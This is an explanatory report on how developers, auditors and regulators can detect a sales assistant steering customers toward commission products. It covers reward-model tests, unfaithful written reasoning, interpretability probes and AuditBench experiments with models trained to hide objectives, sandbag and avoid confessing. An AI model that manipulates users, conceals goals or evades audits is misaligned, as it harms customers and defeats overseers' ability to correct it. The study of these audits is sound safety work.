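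Often engineers have no such formula to read, because the reward comes from a reward model trained on people's ratings. But they can test a reward model more easily than an assistant. They could take 500 conversations about damp walls and write two versions of each reply, identical except that one admits a purifier won't help. If the reward model scores the version without the admission higher in 400 of them, training on its scores would favour leaving the admission out. The engineers would learn this before the assistant starts leaving it out, and without waiting for it to produce the bad reply by chance.

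Training logs can help explain where a behaviour came from. Developers usually save copies of a model during training, and they could run the commission test on each one. If the gap first appears in the week when commission was added to the reward, and grows from then on, commission is the most likely cause. The case would be stronger if they trained a second model in the same way but without the commission. Han and colleagues at Meta made a similar comparison by varying the weight on users' heart reactions. The logs should also include the versions that the company rejected, because a company that keeps releasing whichever version earns the most commission is optimizing for commission, even if the training reward leaves it out.

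### Written reasoning and internal representations

Many models write out their reasoning before they reply. If an assistant writes "she's too tired to check, so recommend the purifier", that is strong evidence that it is exploiting her tiredness. Reasoning that contains nothing like this is much weaker evidence that the assistant isn't manipulating her. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) reports tests in which models' reasoning often didn't mention details that had changed their choices.

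Training may be part of the cause. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reward model given only the text can't distinguish genuine reasoning from a justification made up afterwards. A model could therefore receive the full reward for good reasons that had nothing to do with its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that how well reasoning reflects the real process depends on the task as well as the model, so a developer can't certify a model's reasoning once and rely on it from then on.

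Written reasoning can still suggest hypotheses to test. If the assistant writes that it chose the purifier for its quiet fan, an evaluator can make the fan noisy and see whether the recommendation changes. If the recommendation stays the same, the quiet fan was probably not the reason.

Developers can also examine a model's internal representations, the patterns of activity in its network as it processes text. A tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks this activity into features, some of which correspond to ideas people recognize. Suppose it reveals a feature that is active when customers sound tired. This proves little about manipulation, because a considerate assistant should also notice tiredness. The developer has to suppress the feature and see whether the assistant stops recommending purifiers for damp walls. This is another counterfactual test, but it changes the model's internal activity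 instead of the conversation.

### Audits for hidden objectives

To find out how well audits work, researchers plant an objective in a model and see whether others can find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two such experiments from 2025. In the first, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that audited the model without knowing its objective found it. In the second, auditors had to identify models that deliberately underperformed in tests. Auditors who could only converse with the models, and couldn't examine their internals, were unable to identify them.

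Sheshadri and colleagues then built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, for a larger comparison of methods. For example, one tried to make users emotionally attached to it, one gave in to users who were wrong, and one praised the work of Anthropic's researchers but treated everyone else's normally. The team taught some models their behaviour through example conversations and others through invented documents that described it. They also trained all 56 models not to confess.

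The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that is now over a year old, so a current one might do better. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses each time. With ordinary conversation alone, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool raised this to 58%. With that tool, a second AI model wrote many different text openings, and the model under investigation continued them as plain documents instead of as a chat.

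Tools for looking inside the models raised auditing success from 40% to 47% on average for the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it overall for the models with the more effective training against confession. For the hardest group, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary conversation by more than about 2 percentage points.

The agent reliably noticed flattery and attempts at emotional bonding just by chatting, because these appear in ordinary replies. It rarely noticed the special treatment of Anthropic's researchers that way, since it had no reason to pretend to be one. It did better when it had the model write the *user's* messages. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 investigations of one version and 14 of 16 of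 another. The same method might help find a model that has learned to exploit some group of users, such as the gamblers whom Williams and colleagues' model recognized by their favourite colour. An auditor is unlikely to think of testing for a favourite colour, but the model might mention one in the user messages it writes.

Some tools produced false leads. One adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more honest, but models often responded by admitting to faults they didn't have. The agent's success rate fell to 22%. A confession is therefore a poor reason to conclude that a model has a fault unless its behaviour also shows it.

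Real objectives may be harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training of this kind probably leaves clearer traces than behaviour that emerges more diffusely. A shopping assistant trained on commission might learn no distinct goal, only hundreds of small habits, such as mentioning a purifier's award, asking about comfort before price, or leaving out the cheapest model when someone is in a hurry. An auditor looking for one secret objective would find nothing, but comparing the assistant with a version trained without the commission would still show the combined effect of these habits.

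### Who can find out what

A single customer can learn very little about an assistant's objective. Even if she knew that it recommends the purifier 34% of the time with a commission and 22% without, one recommendation would raise the odds of a commission by a factor of only about 1.5. Starting from even odds, she would need about 80 conversations on average to reach odds of 20 to 1. She is also unlikely to sense that something is wrong. In Salvi and colleagues' study, only 22% of people who used the persuasive chatbot reported any bias.

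But the customer can protect herself without knowing the assistant's objective. Maier and colleagues added a short request to the customer's message, asking for a neutral table of all the flights and then the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 47% to 1% across the ten open-weight models, and from 53% to zero for two OpenAI models. The request works partly because it takes the decision away from the assistant. It would help less when the cheapest product is often the wrong one, or when the assistant chooses which products go in the table.

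Outside researchers can show that an assistant's advice varies with the operator's payoff, and can identify which customers are worse off as a result. To do this, they need a way to vary the commission, thousands of conversations on the site that customers use, and some realistic customer histories. They can't normally tell whether the cause is the system prompt, the training or a separate program that ranks the products. The cause hardly matters to a customer, but the company needs to know it to fix the problem.

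A regulator with the power to demand records can find out what a system is optimizing. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in August 2026, which made it subject to independent audits and gave researchers a way to access its data. A regulator could obtain the rewards, the rejected versions and the results of the company's own experiments, and use them to establish the operator's aim and the training objective. If the company never tested the effect of a sales commission, the most useful request may be a new experiment, in which the company switches the commission off for a random half of its customers and reports who bought what.

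Only the developer can retrain the assistant without the commission and see what changes, which gives the best available evidence of whether the commission caused its behaviour. The developer can also test the reward model, suppress internal features and check whether the assistant's written reasoning is accurate. Even together, these tests won't identify everything the assistant has learned to pursue. Someone else should choose the test conditions, because the developer may lose money if the results are bad. Otherwise the developer could test the assistant only on customers with pollen allergies, who need the product that pays the commission.
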